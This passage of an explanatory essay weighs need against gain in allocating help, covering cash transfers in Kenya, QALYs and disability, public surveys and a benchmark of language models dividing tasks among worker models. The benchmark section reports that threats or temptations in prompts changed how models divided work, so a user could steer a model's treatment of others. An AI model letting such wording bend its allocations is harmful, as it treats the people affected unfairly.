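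2^(−ξ log₂ y) = y^(−ξ)

The slope of this curve is proportional to y^(−ξ−1), so ρ = ξ + 1. The second column of the table uses this conversion, which is approximate because the researchers first added a fixed amount to every household's figure to avoid values near or below zero.

| ρ | Matching rule | Share of the poorest half chosen | Share of the half that gains most chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adds dollars | 26% | 100% |
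| 1 | Sum rule | 43% | 78% |
| 2 | ξ = 1 | 53% | 68% |
| 4 | ξ = 3 | 64% | 59% |

With ξ at 1, the planner would still choose more of the households that gain most than of the poorest ones. This reverses somewhere between 1 and 3. In the published abstract, Haushofer and colleagues conclude that choosing households by poverty alone is unattractive unless the planner's preferences are "extremely redistributive". That is a fair conclusion about ignoring gains completely, since even with ρ at 4 the planner would pass over 36% of the poorest half. But a designer who sets ξ at 3 to protect people's last bit of power, as Heitzig and Potham's corollary allows, would already give more places to the poorest households than to those that gain most.

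A household that misses out once is likely to miss out again. The researchers simulated a second round of transfers with a mild priority for poorer households, counting a dollar for about 10% more if it went to a household $100 poorer. Of the poorest households left out in the first round, only 11% would get money in the second.

These results come from one program in one region, and Niehaus co-founded GiveDirectly, the charity behind the transfers. They also depend on how well a model can predict gains. When the researchers used simpler statistical methods, the households selected were somewhat poorer but gained substantially less than predicted. A planner with a simpler model could therefore greatly underestimate the conflict between need and gain. The working paper suggests combining several programs, so that cash goes to those who gain most from it while other programs remove whatever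 keeps the poorest from benefiting.

### Health care and quality-adjusted life years

Health services have the most explicit method for directing resources to whoever gains most. Many measure the benefit of a treatment in quality-adjusted life years, or QALYs. A year in full health is one QALY, and a year in worse health counts for a fraction of one, usually based on how members of the public rate that state of health. A drug that gives a patient four extra years in a state rated 0.5 produces 2 QALYs.

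A health service that maximizes total quality-adjusted life years (QALYs) can disfavor disabled patients in the same way that the sum rule disfavors B. Suppose a treatment costs £200,000 and gives a patient ten more years of life. For someone who would otherwise be in full health, those years count as 10 QALYs, at £20,000 each. For someone with a lasting disability that the public rates at 0.5, they count as 5 QALYs, at £40,000 each. If the service pays at most £30,000 per QALY, it would fund the treatment only for the first patient. In the 1980s, the philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because a person who already has a disability also gets lower priority for life-saving care.

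QALYs count against disabled people when a treatment saves their lives but leaves the disability as it was. But a treatment that improves the disability can produce many QALYs, because there is more room for improvement. Members of the public tend to rate many disabilities as worse than people who live with them do. Using the public's ratings therefore makes a cure look more valuable and a longer life with the disability look less valuable.

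The objection has shaped American law. In 1992 the federal government rejected Oregon's plan to ration treatments under Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, partly because Oregon had used ratings that might undervalue life with a disability. Oregon won approval for a revised plan the next year. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the program for older and disabled people, from using a cost per QALY as a threshold for what it covers. A 2024 federal regulation goes further by prohibiting health programs that receive federal money from denying or limiting care using a measure that discounts the value of extending a life because of disability. None of these rules bans QALYs from research.

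One alternative differs from the QALY only in how it counts added years of life. The Institute for Clinical and Economic Review, an American organization that assesses drug prices, reports this measure, called the equal value of life years gained, alongside the QALY. It counts each added year as 0.851 for every patient, which is roughly the average rating for the American population. In the example above, both patients would gain 8.51 units at about £23,500 per unit. The drawback is that a drug gets no extra credit for making those added years healthier.

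England kept the QALY and added a form of priority weighting. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which recommends treatments for the National Health Service, usually judges a treatment for everyone with a given condition, so it doesn't rank individual patients by their other disabilities. Its normal limit was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY for about two decades, and in December 2025 the government agreed to raise this to £25,000 to £35,000. Since 2022 NICE has also given more weight to health gains when the condition is severe. The weight is 1.2 if people with the condition lose at least 12 QALYs, or 85% of the QALYs they could otherwise expect, and 1.7 if they lose at least 18 QALYs or 95%.

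With a weight of 1.7, a treatment that costs £50,000 per QALY is assessed as if it cost about £29,400. This priority is mild compared with Heitzig and Potham's formula. With ξ at 1, their formula counts a person's gains 1.7 times as much when that person is about three-quarters of a bit behind, and the weight keeps rising as the gap widens. NICE's highest weight is fixed, so a treatment that does very little for the sickest patients can still fail the cost-effectiveness test. The weights also depend on the health lost to the condition being treated, so they don't directly address Harris's complaint about a patient whose disability is unrelated to the treatment.

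### What people want a helper to do

A designer might hope to settle the matter by asking people how a helper should treat several people at once. Gates, Griffiths and Dragan (2020), in *How to Be Helpful to Multiple People at Once*, asked participants to act as a manager who must choose one drink to serve to two guests. Participants saw how happy each of four drinks would make each guest. In one example, the choices come to this:

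| | Drink 1 | Drink 2 | Drink 3 | Drink 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less happy guest | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Happier guest | 4 | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Total | 7 | 13 | 15 | 14 |

Drink 3 has the highest total. Drink 2 is best for the guest who does worse, which makes it the maximin choice. Drink 1 leaves the smallest gap, but it is worse for both guests than Drink 2. Drink 4 makes one guest as happy as possible.

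Maximin described participants' decisions best across many such choices, though participants also gave some weight to the total and to equality. They shifted toward choosing the highest total when the researchers told them that they were players in the task. In later experiments with several steps, participants still favored the person who ended up worst off, and they focused more on the final result than on each step.

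This is evidence against the plain sum rule as a description of what people want, but it doesn't show that they would accept maximin however much the better-off lose. If the points in the table were bits, Heitzig and Potham's formula would rank Drink 2 above Drink 3 whenever ξ is above about 0.32. That is a weak priority, and in Example 1 it would leave B with no hours. When a participant chose Drink 2, the happier guest got 3 fewer points and the other got 1 more. The four rules that Gates and colleagues compared did not include priority weighting, so their results don't show how participants would respond if the same 1-point gain meant that the happier guest lost 30 points or 300.

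The drinks task also leaves out need, since nobody in it is ill or poor, and neither guest is harder to please for a reason that might seem unfair. Surveys on health care come closer to Paul's situation. In 1995 Erik Nord and colleagues reported that Australians gave very limited support to maximizing total health when it meant less care for elderly people and for patients with little potential to improve. Only a moderate share would favor patients who could improve a lot over those who could improve a little.

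In 1996 Peter Ubel and colleagues asked prospective jurors, medical ethicists and experts in medical decision making to choose between two screening tests. A health program could afford a cheap test for everybody, which would save 1,000 lives, or a better test for half of the people, which would save 1,100. Among the jurors, 56% chose the cheap test, as did 53% of the ethicists and 41% of the experts. Many people will evidently accept saving about a tenth fewer lives so that everybody is tested, though many others, including most of the experts, would not. The people who would have missed out on the better test were no harder to help than the rest, so the survey measures support for equal treatment more than concern for those who gain least.

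Both surveys are about thirty years old, and answers to such questions depend heavily on wording. The surveys still give a designer a reason to ask the people a service is meant to help whether they want the highest total, rather than assume that they do.

### How language models divide scarce work

A designer might also let a language model decide the division without giving it a formula. In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested how 20 leading models of the time would divide work. Each model acted as a manager that assigned math problems and factual questions to 12 workers, which were smaller language models of very different ability. The researchers treated each assignment as a job opportunity and ran 63 simulations with 50 tasks each. They grouped tasks so that the same workers tended to do best throughout. The manager could therefore get more done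 by relying on a few strong workers, but this left less work for the others.

Efficiency was measured as correct answers per unit of cost, with longer answers costing more. Fairness was measured as 1 minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. A score of 1 means every worker got the same number of tasks. If some of the 12 workers split all the tasks equally and the rest get none, the score is the fraction who got tasks, such as 0.5 for six workers.

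| Manager | Fairness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that picks the worker with fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.90 |
| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.80 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.637 | 47.61 |
| Grok-4 | 0.619 | 34.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.490 | 68.93 |
| GPT-5 (high setting) | 0.415 | 44.26 |
| Rule that picks among the most efficient workers | 0.250 | 122.19 |

All 20 models divided the work less evenly than random choice would have. Their scores ranged from 0.415 to 0.637, as if five to eight workers had shared all of it. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the models have a strong utilitarian tendency.

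The efficiency figures suggest that the models may instead have favored workers they expected to be good, without keeping track of who was productive. A good utilitarian manager would have come close to the efficiency of the simple rule that picks among the most efficient workers, but the best model reached only 57% of it. Grok-4 did worse than the fairest rule on both measures. When Shi and colleagues multiplied the two scores for an overall score, both simple rules beat every model, and only five models beat random choice. The experiment made productivity hard to track, because the models saw only the three most recent turns and a rating of each worker's general ability.

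It was also easy to change how the models divided work. They divided it less evenly when the researchers limited the length of their output, and more evenly but somewhat less efficiently when prompts used threats or temptations. A user who knew what to write might therefore be able to change how a model acting as a manager treated everyone else.

Developers have since replaced the leading models in this test, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones. The workers were programs with nothing at stake, and the manager's instructions gave it no reason to consider anyone's poverty or disability. But GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were near the top of a popular chat ranking and came last and second to last in this test, which shows that a model's score for conversation is a poor predictor of how it will divide work.

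### What applies to an assistant that maximizes empowerment

The mistake in the Austrian plan could easily recur at the library. An assistant's developers will find it much easier to predict which users will succeed than how much an hour of help would change, because that requires knowing what would have happened without the hour. If they allocate hours by predicted success instead, the assistant will neglect people who would have gained a good deal, and it won't even maximize the total gain. The library could check for this by assigning a small part of the hours at random and comparing the results.

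The problem with QALYs comes from the arithmetic, so it also applies to empowerment. Help that saves time is worth fewer bits to someone with fewer options, just as an extra year of life is worth fewer QALYs to someone whose years have a lower rating. A designer could adopt the American fix and count an hour saved equally for everyone, but the assistant would then no longer be maximizing empowerment.

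People with the worst prospects gained more from temporary jobs in Austria, while the poorest households gained less from cash in Kenya, so neither study shows whether Paul would gain less than Ruth from an assistant. The Kenyan figures also don't provide a suitable value of ξ for a library, because they depend on how unequal the households were and on treating consumption as if it were control.

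The experiment with language models applies mainly to assistants that decide for themselves how to divide their time. An assistant that calculates each person's gain and follows a fixed formula would not be sensitive to wording as the models were, but errors in its estimates could affect it just as much.

The Austrian court accepted the employment system because an adviser made the final decision about each person. That reasoning would not apply to an AI assistant that decided whom to spend its hours on, with nobody reviewing the cases it turned away.
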